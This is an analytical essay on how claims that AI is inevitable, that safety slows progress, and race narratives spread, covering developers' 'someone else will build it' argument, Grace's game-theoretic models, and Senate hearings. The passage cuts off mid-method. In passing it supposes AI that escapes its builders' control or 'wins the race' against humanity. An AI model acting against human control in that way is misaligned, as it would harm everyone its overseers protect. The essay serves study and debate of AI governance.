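# How claims that AI is inevitable, or that safety slows progress, spread and what effect they have

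## What a framing is and how its effects are studied

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) relies on a few claims that speakers often treat as settled. The inevitability claim is that AI development, or its present course and pace, will happen whatever anyone decides. The trade-off claim is that safety work and safety rules slow technical or economic progress. In the race narrative, AI development is a contest, usually between the United States and China, that one side will win. Executives, legislators, campaigners and journalists make these claims. Researchers in communication, political science and the sociology of technology study how the claims spread and whether they change what people do.

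Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether it has had an effect. A false claim can circulate for years without changing any votes, and companies can profit from repeating something true. Answering either question requires first stating the claim precisely. Researchers have several terms for doing this (framing, narrative, mindset, imaginary), which people outside the field tend to use interchangeably.

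### Framings, narratives, mindsets and imaginaries

Communication researchers commonly start from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993). To frame something is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A text need not contain all four. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters presented civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' aggression, and commended American support for the other side.

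Suppose a company announces that it is training a model ten times the size of its last one. Speakers could frame the announcement in at least five ways. The last row of the table concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | People lack cures, tutors and cheap expertise | Too little machine intelligence | The company is doing good | Let it build, and fund more |
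| Race | A Chinese laboratory may get there first | Heavy investment by a rival state | Falling behind is the real danger | Speed up permits and chip supply |
| Trade-off | New rules may delay the model | Cautious regulators | Delay costs growth | Drop or soften the rules |
| Inevitability | Society is not ready | The advance of technology itself | Nobody is to blame | Adapt |
| Existential risk | The company may lose control of the model | A decision to scale up without adequate safeguards | The company is reckless | Stop or license such training |

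Several of these descriptions could be accurate at once, but they leave out different things. Entman thought that what a framing omits could matter as much as what it includes in guiding an audience. In the inevitability row, no one acts except in the remedy, where everyone has to adapt.

A framing can be a single adjective, but a narrative needs several parts, including a sequence of events. Jones and Crow, in *Mastering the art of the narrative*, list a setting, a plot, characters and a moral, which is the solution to the policy problem. Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, build a research programme on the idea that stories are central to how people understand the world. A race narrative about the training run has a setting (two rival powers), a hero (the American company), a villain (the rival state), a plot in which the hero's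 lead shrinks, and the moral that nobody should slow the hero down.

Cultural mindsets are the taken-for-granted ways an audience makes sense of an issue. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a FrameWorks Institute guide for advocates, distinguishes them from opinions. Polls record what people think about a policy, while research on mindsets looks at how they think. One person holds several mindsets, some of them in competition. FrameWorks identifies four about AI in the United States. People see AI as innovation and therefore as basically good, as the opponent of humans, as a consumer product that only some can afford, or as an otherwise objective tool that causes harm when bad actors misuse it. A reader thinking in terms of innovation would take news of the larger model to mean a better assistant, while one thinking of AI against humans would take it to mean lost jobs. Inevitability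 is not among the four, but it clearly fits the human-versus-AI mindset, because FrameWorks found that people who think this way have trouble seeing the humans who design and run the systems.

The sociologist of science Sheila Jasanoff and her colleague Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the remaining term, sociotechnical imaginary, in 2009. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne's *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept, quotes Jasanoff's later definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" attainable through science and technology. The 2009 version dealt with nations, and the 2015 revision added corporations, social movements and professional societies. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit, less tied to one issue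 and less directed at a goal than problem frames, and as often accompanying the active use of state power. An approving headline about the company's data centre is only a framing, but an imaginary is at work if ministers set aside land, electricity and public money for the data centre because they and their officials share a picture of a prosperous country running on AI.

### Three strengths of the inevitability claim

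People who call AI inevitable may mean any of three things:

- **The arrival claim:** somebody will build some form of advanced AI at some time.
- **The fixed-course claim:** nobody can change the present course and pace of development.
- **The futility claim:** resistance is pointless, so no attempt to slow, redirect or refuse AI is worth making.

The arrival claim does not entail the other two. It says that advanced AI will appear at some date under every policy governments might realistically adopt. The fixed-course claim requires that date, and the kind of system that appears, to be the same under every such policy. Suppose advanced AI would arrive in 2030 without a licensing law and in 2045 with one. The arrival claim would be true because somebody would build it either way, but the fixed-course claim would be false because the law would delay it by fifteen years.

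Objecting to AI would not necessarily be futile even if its course were fixed. People who objected could not change the date or the design, but they could still influence who pays for damage, who gets access and how well hospitals or schools prepare. A successful delay would also disprove the claim that the course is fixed without disproving the claim that AI will arrive.

Speakers rarely specify which one they mean. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut on proposals to pause AI development: "I don't think it's going to happen." This is a forecast about pace, and senators' own decisions help determine whether it comes true. The same paper quotes Michael Rothschild, a writer who believed capitalism was inevitable, as calling opposition to a natural phenomenon "a waste of time and mental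 energy". Applied to AI, this is the futility claim, which holds only if AI development is more like a natural phenomenon than a series of investment decisions.

The fixed-course claim usually rests on some version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The term probably goes back to the American economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929). The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguished a hard version, in which a technology's development follows inevitably once it enters a culture, from a soft one, in which social context also affects whether and how people adopt it. Critics commonly object that investors, engineers, customers and governments choose which technologies get built, and that different choices would have led to different machines. The historian David Nye says that most historians of technology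 reject determinism, but that it remains influential in public life and can lead citizens to believe they have no say.

That objection works well against the idea that machines develop by themselves, but less well against a determinist who argues from competition. If every company expects its rivals to continue, each may decide that its own restraint would achieve nothing, and the result can be very hard to change even though people chose every step. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task that a human can. It concludes that if AGI does become inevitable, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. A claim is self-fulfilling if it becomes true, or truer, because people believe it and act on it. Such claims are hard to test, because an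 observer who sees companies speeding up cannot tell from the speed alone what they would have done without the belief.

Some technology commentators, like sellers of AI, write as if the future were fixed. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, closely read 31 texts by prominent commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Enthusiasts wrote 13 of the texts, people who expect catastrophe wrote 10, critics of both camps wrote 5, and 3 presented several views. The researchers found an assumption that time is "linear, ineluctable, and cumulative", and they argue that writers who credit AI with its own agency portray people as able only to react. They picked the texts for visibility and range, so the proportions are weak evidence about commentary in general. Some of the writers who predict catastrophe also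 demand a halt, so they must think that the course can change, which is in tension with the researchers' reading.

### How a claim becomes common sense

A claim that people once argued over can become an assumption they no longer notice making, in four steps. First, someone puts the claim in words that others can borrow. Second, others repeat it. Third, people with no stake in the claim adopt it. Fourth, speakers use it as a premise for a further conclusion without arguing for it.

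In a 2024 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that after thousands of years of compounding discovery, "we have figured out how to melt sand", turn it into chips and get artificial intelligence out of them. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) reads this passage as making a series of choices look like a natural development. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) reads it slightly differently, saying that the word "we" gives agency to humanity and that the sense of inevitability comes from the talk of "compounding" progress. Both readings are plausible, but Altman introduced the passage as "one narrow way to look at human history" and listed human will among the things that pave the path ahead. People who repeat only the part about sand and chips leave out those qualifications.

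Repeating an idea makes it more salient, but Entman notes that readers may miss even a heavily emphasised idea if it clashes with what they already believe. It also matters whether people outside the AI industry adopt a claim, because listeners can discount an executive's forecast as a sales pitch but have no such reason to discount a teacher's or a judge's.

Entman illustrates the last step with the debate before the Gulf War of 1991. American political elites disagreed about whether to go to war at once or try sanctions first, with war likely later. They tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. By their usual standards, journalists did not treat views outside that range as news, so those views won few adherents and politicians felt no pressure to consider them. The equivalent for AI would be a hearing on how to manage the next model at which nobody asks whether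 the company should train it.

True claims go through the same steps. For example, hardly anyone now argues for the claim that smoking causes lung cancer before relying on it. So when people rely on a claim without arguing for it, that is a reason to go back and check it, but not evidence that the claim is false.

National AI strategies show governments at the last step. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) studied the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They chose documents that governments had labelled and published as AI strategy between 2016 and 2020 and that contained some policy measures, and added an American text from 2021, after the change of administration. This gave them 14 documents, five from the United States and three from each of the other countries. Using interpretative discourse analysis, they read the documents closely without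 regard to country, grouped recurring themes into rhetorical building blocks, and worked out how the blocks fitted together as an argument.

Governments in all four countries made much the same argument. They first presented AI as inevitable. President Macron said the revolution would not come in 50 or 60 years but "is happening today". They then argued that competition made AI necessary. A German strategy paper warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow", and the US Department of Defense predicted that failure to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower living standards. Finally, they described the future as uncertain again, full of hopes and dangers, and offered to lead. The Chinese plan called for stronger organisational leadership, and Macron promised to build "the true renaissance that Europe needs".

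Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent, because a leader cannot steer a force that nobody controls. Governments use something like the fixed-course claim to establish urgency and drop it when it would make them redundant. Their goals also varied widely. Germany stressed manufacturing and ethics, France a humanist mission, the United States free enterprise and the American worker, and China social order and monitoring.

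The finding is convincing as a description of these documents, although part of the uniformity comes from the sample, since a government that publishes an AI strategy has already decided that AI matters. Bareis and Katzenbach also claim that governments help to bring their visions about by attaching money and rules to them, perhaps to the point of locking a country in. They draw on earlier sociology, particularly the work of Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who described how a technical option becomes a promise and then a requirement that others must support. The mechanism is credible, but Bareis and Katzenbach do not trace any budget item back to a particular statement in a strategy.

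### How researchers look for effects

Content analysis is the systematic coding of texts, by people or software, to find which framings occur and how often. Coders need questions that two of them would answer the same way. One such question, from *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), is whether a text depicts AI development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency. With enough texts, researchers can show that a framing became more common, or that it appeared on company blogs before newspapers. But counts can mislead. A search for the word "inevitable" also picks up speakers who deny that AI is inevitable, and Entman complained of coders who add up positive and negative statements as if readers noticed all of them equally. He also cautioned that finding a frame in a text "does not guarantee" that it influences the audience.

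Researchers use process tracing to study why an actual decision was made. They reconstruct the decision from documents and interviews and check whether a suspected cause contributed to it. Someone who suspects that the race narrative defeated a bill would collect drafts, staff memos, diaries and dates, and work out what evidence to expect under each rival explanation. A company's briefing cannot explain why a committee deleted a clause if the deletion came a week before the briefing. But a memo that recommends the deletion and cites the briefing as the reason would considerably strengthen the suspicion. The method is hard to apply because offices withhold files and participants remember their own motives favorably, and findings about one bill may not apply to the next.

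Opinion polls measure how a sample of people answer at one time, and pollsters can track change by repeating a question in the same words. A poll can show that most adults expect AI to eliminate jobs, but not where they got that expectation. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Entman cites a finding by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock that a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

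In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different messages. If the answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the messages. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported the classic demonstration of a wording effect in 1984. They described a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and offered a choice between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Seventy-two percent of respondents chose the certain programme. When the researchers described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

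Researchers test messages about AI in similar ways. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the organisation worked with 8,255 people across the United States between December 2022 and August 2024, in short interviews, focus groups and survey experiments. Such experiments can show that a message shifts answers, but many don't test whether the shift lasts or survives an opponent's reply, and survey respondents aren't deciding on an actual bill. An effective message also isn't necessarily true, since FrameWorks looks for frames that move people towards ideas its researchers chose beforehand.

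These limits matter most when a politician repeats an industry phrase. Suppose an executive testifies that AI is unstoppable, and a senator uses the same word and then votes against a moratorium. The testimony may have persuaded her. Or she may have opposed moratoriums for years and found the phrase useful, voted with her party, or weighed the evidence and reached the executive's conclusion independently. A researcher could not tell from the transcript which of these happened.

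*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* claims that the logic of inevitability has a "direct impact" on how senators think about their role, which is more than a transcript can show. Blumenthal's remark about a pause shows him reasoning from a forecast, but not where he got the forecast or what he would have done without it. Evidence of impact would have to come from what he said before the hearings, changes that he or his staff made to a draft afterwards, and a comparison with similar senators who had not heard the testimony.

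## The argument among AI developers that someone else will build it

Some founders of the leading AI companies think that AI could kill everyone, and they build it anyway. Their usual justification is a version of the inevitability claim:

1. Advanced AI is feasible, and it would be enormously valuable to whoever had it.
2. Several companies or states are able to build it.
3. No agreement could bind all of them.
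4. So somebody will build it.
5. A careful builder would be better than a careless one.
6. So we, who are careful, should build it.

The first half of the argument is meant to establish only the arrival claim, which isn't enough to justify a founder's decision to build. If a company could delay a dangerous system fifteen years by staying out, staying out might be the careful choice. A founder who uses the argument must also believe that staying out would cause little delay, which is close to the fixed-course claim.

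### Where developers make the argument

Sam Altman put the argument to Elon Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He had been considering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with many of the top 50 or so people in the field working on it and a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it. OpenAI launched that December, with both men among its founders.

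Musk also worried about who would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*). He later tried to fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but wrote that even then the chance of being "a counterweight to Google" was small but not zero (Fortune, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024).

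Altman's 2015 email is unusually good evidence that the inevitability claim influenced a decision to develop AI. He gave his reason in private, seven months before OpenAI's launch, and his proposal follows directly from it. But he was writing to a prospective backer who feared Google, so he may have chosen the argument to suit the reader. People also start companies for money, fame and curiosity, and the email cannot show that Altman would not have started OpenAI if he had thought AI could be stopped.

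Eight years later OpenAI made the case publicly in a May 2023 blog post about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Altman wrote it with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. *The Power of Inevitability* (Nieborg, Karppi and boyd, 2025) quotes the central passage, which follows the argument almost line by line. The founders wrote that the benefits are "tremendous", that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year, and that the number of actors building it is "rapidly increasing". Stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might not work. They concluded, "So we have to get it right." They also described superintelligence as "inherently part of the technological path we are on", but this adds nothing to their other reasons because it assumes that the path can't change, which is the point in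 dispute.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. The company calls this a bet. The "if" makes the claim more careful than Altman's email, but Anthropic is acting as though the condition holds by spending its investors' money on the bet.

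Musk left OpenAI and in 2023 started another company, xAI. Hagy (2023), a Fortune reporter, wrote that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligent system that would still serve human interests.

### Whether AI is feasible, valuable and within reach of several builders

The argument from competition predates Altman. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini, traces it to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable, although he said nobody could yet predict the technical process that would bring it about. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he gave three mechanisms: the steady acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. He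 argued that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to be first.

Fisher and Severini use "transformationalists" for people who take it for granted that AI could soon reach AGI and transform society, and "skeptics" for a more mixed group who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak variant, depending on how much uncertainty its members admit. Vinge was a strong transformationalist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weak position in 2009, when he wrote that the outcome was likely if present trends in technology continued and superintelligence turned out to be feasible, neither of which anyone could guarantee.

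The inventor Ray Kurzweil conceded that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but argued that progress as a whole stays exponential because new technologies replace old ones, each with a steeper curve than the last. Fisher and Severini compared him with the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

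The study is a history of ideas and has no sample or measurements. It shows that confident forecasts of AGI depend on beliefs about history that no engineer can check, which is a serious problem for anyone who says AGI is certain. It is less of a problem for the argument that someone else will build AGI, which requires only weak transformationalism. A founder who puts the chance of AGI at 60 percent has nearly as much reason to worry about a careless rival as one who puts it at 100 percent.

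Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, questions whether the technology would be worth having. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she points out that nobody builds machines that are useless to their owners. A superintelligent system that would probably destroy the world when its owner asked it to do something would be worse than useless, so nobody would have an economic incentive to build it. She allows two exceptions. The builders may be wrong about the danger, or the harm may come so late that people accept it for a chance at scientific success. These exceptions seem to describe the situation fairly well, since developers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and the models they sell on the way to AGI are already useful to their customers.

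Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all trying to build advanced AI, so it is hard to dispute that several companies can. However, there are this many builders partly because of the argument itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic exist because their founders accepted it. Money also limits the number. OpenAI (2024) said that building AGI needed far more resources than its founders had imagined. It had announced a $1 billion commitment at its launch, but as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The cost of matching last year's best model may fall every year, as the 2023 blog post implies, while the cost of building next year's best model rises. In that case, only a few very large companies can keep building the most advanced models, and governments can identify them.

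### Whether competition defeats every agreement

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a theory, military–economic adaptationism, that would explain why agreements fail. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the theory in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Historians who reject technological determinism often say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe agrees, and adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

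When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it until one group adopts it and gains an advantage in wealth or war. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds of this, every surviving group uses the technology. It looks as though the technology drove history, although people made each decision. This could explain how a change can spread without benefiting most of those who live through it. Dafoe mentions the agricultural revolution, after which the health and welfare of the typical person probably declined for a long time.

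Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up technology adoption, because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. Their argument is about adoption rather than invention, and they note that states overwhelmingly use technology invented abroad. Dafoe's mechanism has the same limit. It explains very well why others follow once one group has a working technology that gives it an edge, but it is less useful for judging whether anybody has to go first, or how soon. Competition also rewards only technology that helps its owner, so it would not favour a system that its owner cannot control, at least once people discovered the lack of control.

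Dafoe also thinks the answer depends on scale. Over centuries and across many rival states, competition may leave little room for choice. Whether a licensing law would delay a particular kind of model by five years is a question on a much smaller scale, where the details of decisions matter more. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, interprets the open door in the opposite way from Dafoe. Following the historian Alex Roland, he says that people exercise choice twice, when they invent the technology and again when they decide to use it.

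Critics of inevitability talk say it deprives citizens of the power to imagine alternatives. Dafoe replied in the interview that people who want to shape history should not have "a naive model of what's possible" and should put their energy where it will have a lasting effect. He was warning against wasted effort without claiming that trying to shape history is futile. 80,000 Hours posted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum under a title that combines inevitability with the possibility of influence: *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable & how to shape AI development anyway*.

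Grace disputes the premise with history. She writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and lists valuable ones that people have slowed or abandoned out of concern for safety or ethics:

- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Researchers who worked on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.
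- Hardly anyone in any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, even though countries have made no explicit agreement with each other and might become more competitive by doing it.
- States have held back from nuclear and biological weapons, and perhaps chemical ones, although Grace adds that these may simply not be very useful.

She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930.

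Restraint has also failed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Grace counts nuclear non-proliferation as an impressive success, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could build them. But nine countries do have them, and the two largest arsenals grew for decades before they shrank.

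How much these failures matter depends on what one violator can do. He Jiankui's experiment harmed the children he experimented on but gave China no power over anyone, so the restraint survived it. The Soviet case is more worrying for AI because a state that has signed a treaty may cheat where it sees a military advantage, though a laboratory for growing pathogens is much easier to hide than the data centres that train the largest AI models. But many of Grace's examples are medical products that a national regulator could hold up without giving a rival state any advantage, and cloning has no quick military or commercial benefit either. An agreement on AI would have to hold with very few failures even though the technology has military value and a large, immediate commercial benefit, and none of her cases combines all of these.

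Grace's examples refute the claim that delay is impossible, but not the claim that the technology will eventually arrive, since most of them involve a technology that came later or spread less. She thinks many people confuse these claims. They see no value in a delay if nobody can stall AI forever, or in a regulation if it won't stop every dangerous project. There may well be no agreement that could bind every developer, but one that bound the five best-funded could still delay the technology for years, unless the sixth were just as fast.

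Agreement also does not require a treaty. Grace argues that large numbers of people can behave alike because they have similar interests or fear disapproval. In Grace's deliberately silly examples, people all over the world refrain from eating sand because it does them no good, and from wearing Victorian clothes in the street because it would be odd. Countries could likewise pass similar laws on AI without negotiating them, if each came to believe that the technology threatened it. This depends on all of them believing it at about the same time, and so far their governments do not.

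### What one more builder does to the others

Suppose that somebody else will indeed build advanced AI. Whether a careful company should then join in depends on what its joining does to the danger, and Grace offers a simple model of this. Two players each own ten units of wealth, and building weapons costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds while the other does not takes everything the other has. In what she calls a suicide race, everyone loses everything if anyone builds. In the mixed case, building by either player brings a 50 percent chance of destruction, and if the players survive, the rules of the arms race apply. The average payoffs to one of them are these:

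| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50 percent chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a company does best to build, whatever its rival does. In the suicide race, it does best never to build. In the mixed case, it does best to match its rival, because abstaining is better if the rival abstains (0 against −1) and building is better if the rival builds (−6 against −10). Both companies could then abstain quite stably if each trusted the other to do so.

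With these payoffs, building alone is worthwhile as long as the chance of destruction is below 45 percent. This is a problem for Grace's argument, because she cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent, which would put the players back in the arms race. But she made the payoffs up, as she says herself, and counted extinction as no worse than losing one's wealth to a rival. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8 percent.

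The case for joining a rival who is already building stays just as strong when extinction is counted as worse, however, because the model assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Suppose that a single builder brings a 10 percent risk of extinction, and that extinction counts as a loss of 100 units. Staying out is then worth −19 on average, and joining is worth −11. But if competition between the two builders raises the risk above 18 percent, staying out is better. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units, a rise of 0.8 of a percentage point is enough to make staying out better. So "someone else will build it" justifies building only if the newcomer barely speeds up the others, or makes the result safer by more than enough to compensate.

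The record since 2015 suggests that new AI developers speed up existing ones. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as an alternative to Google. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* notes that AI development accelerated dramatically after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody can know what Google would have done without OpenAI, but it might have released something similar a year or two later. A careful developer that enters early gives up a delay of that length.

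The best reply for the careful builder is that it also makes others safer. Its staff learn how frontier models behave by working on them, and they can argue for safer choices from inside the industry. Grace lists both points among the objections to slowing down. She answers with a second model, a spreadsheet in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one setting, AI that its builders have failed to align with their own goals has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and your rival puts everything into speed. Putting everything into safety cuts your chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero, but half of your safety work carries over to the rival. This is still your best choice in the model, because it brings the likely winner halfway to a safe system.

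The result depends on the assumptions that half of the safety work carries over and that a company can do useful safety research without training its own frontier models. Anthropic's founders would probably deny the second. Grace admits that her models "probably aren't very good" and uses them mainly to show that racing is not the obvious choice, which they do.

A company that starts out careful also has to stay careful under competition. In November 2015 Altman planned to write into OpenAI's bylaws that any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity would need the board's consent before release, according to an email that OpenAI later published. OpenAI was then meant to be a nonprofit. It later found that it needed much more money and created a commercial arm, and Nieborg and colleagues observe that its leaders used the mission to justify the restructuring. These changes do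 not prove that OpenAI became careless. But the competitive pressure that supposedly makes AI inevitable also acts on careful companies, so anyone who thinks it is too strong for treaties to restrain should accept that it may also lead a company to change its bylaws.

### Studies of how developers talk

*The Power of Inevitability*, a short conference paper by Nieborg and colleagues, analysed 44 texts by or about OpenAI, including long magazine articles, popular podcasts, company blog posts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails, patents and court documents. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's leaders want to position the company as both the creator and the gatekeeper of AGI. They draw on anxieties such as a new Cold War with China and the threat of superintelligence, and present the company as the solution. OpenAI regularly asks for regulation, but the researchers think it seeks constraints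 that benefit itself.

An email exchange from June 2015, published by Internal Tech Emails as *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, gives this reading some support. Altman suggested waiting for the new laboratory "to get going" before he released a letter on regulating AI, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman also had an innocent reason, because he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was released.

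The paper does not explain how the researchers chose or coded the texts, or how many of the 44 contain an inevitability claim, so it is better read as an interpretation than as a count. It concludes that people who call AI inevitable are expressing a wish more than stating a fact. One reason it gives is that a claim of inevitability would require knowing all the possible choices and courses of action, which nobody can. This is an objection to claims of certainty, but Altman said "almost definitely", which requires less knowledge. The belief could also be true even though OpenAI profits from it.

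*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, by Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge, uses a smaller sample and a more explicit method. He analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He coded individual sentences by, for example, whether they promised a utopian future or presented technology as the driver of progress. For each text, he then calculated the difference between its statements for and against the doctrine, and the smaller side as a percentage of the larger. A text that scored 40 for and 10 against would get 30 and 25 percent, which would mark it as fairly one-sided.

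The executives differed widely. After ChatGPT, their positions moved further apart, while overall support for the doctrine rose. The dominant story combined utopian promises with claims that progress is inevitable. Pérez-Urbina also found that executives commonly acknowledge a risk before proposing more technology, and the argument for a careful builder follows the same pattern. With only 14 texts, a change in a few authors could produce the trend, and he deliberately makes no claims about the effect on readers. But his finding that executives vary is a useful check on studies that treat the industry as having a single strategy.

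### How the argument spreads among developers

The argument passed between people who knew each other or read the same books before it reached company blogs. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and both met Bostrom at least once in 2015. In the same archive, Brockman hoped that OpenAI would "enter the field as a neutral group" and get people to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company winning.

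Recruitment also spreads the argument. Altman's first email was about hiring the best people in the field, and he planned for researchers' employment contracts to mention the board's power over dangerous releases. New staff would have learned from this that they were joining the careful builder. Dafoe informally advised DeepMind's founders while he ran the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, then joined DeepMind because he expected to have more influence inside it. His colleague Jade Leung went from the institute to OpenAI and later to the British government's AI Safety Institute. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe encouraged listeners to join the field as soon as they could. He believes that a few people who are present at critical moments can matter enormously. This is hard to reconcile with his theory that competition overrides individual choices, though both could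 be true if such moments are rare.

The argument spread on forums, and so did later objections to it. Grace describes a near-taboo on proposing to slow AI down, even among people who worried about it. The usual answer was "of course not", and the conversation moved on. One common reason, which she takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, was that pressure would mostly slow the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would build advanced AI first. Another was that campaigning for a slowdown would betray AI researchers, who were friends and allies. She stresses that she saw only a small part of a large community. In 2023 she made her case to a wider readership in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, arguing that the AI itself might win the race.

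Jedlička's account of self-fulfilling beliefs helps explain why such conversations matter. He uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Developers who expect their rivals to build AI have a similar reason to hurry. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank run ends if customers learn that the bank is sound, but a company that learned its rivals had paused might see a chance to overtake them.

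Surveys show more about what AI researchers fear and want than about what they think is possible. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them about their preferred speed of progress, and they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Their answers don't show whether they think anyone can change the present course, because a researcher who wants slower progress but thinks it impossible would give the same answer as one who thinks a licensing law would achieve it.

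## US Senate hearings on AI, 2023–2024

Developers who say someone else will build advanced AI if they don't assume that no law or agreement could bind every builder. Legislators have the most power to prove them wrong, so it matters whether legislators believe them. Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

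Rachel Leach analysed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She argues that industry witnesses gave senators a way of understanding AI that made strong regulation look infeasible or even un-American. Readers can check much of her evidence against the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcripts of the first three hearings, which share the main title *Oversight of A.I.*: 16 May 2023 (published 2024), 25 July 2023 (published 2024) and 12 September 2023 (published 2025).

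### How Leach classified witnesses and coded statements

Leach first listed the witnesses in a table and assigned each to an organised interest, such as the technology industry, academia, media, government or civil society. She then grouped the witnesses' and senators' statements into themes. She coded passages of one to six lines, usually about three, because she was looking for broad themes rather than patterns of wording. As she coded, she wrote memos about which shared understandings of AI arose in the hearings.

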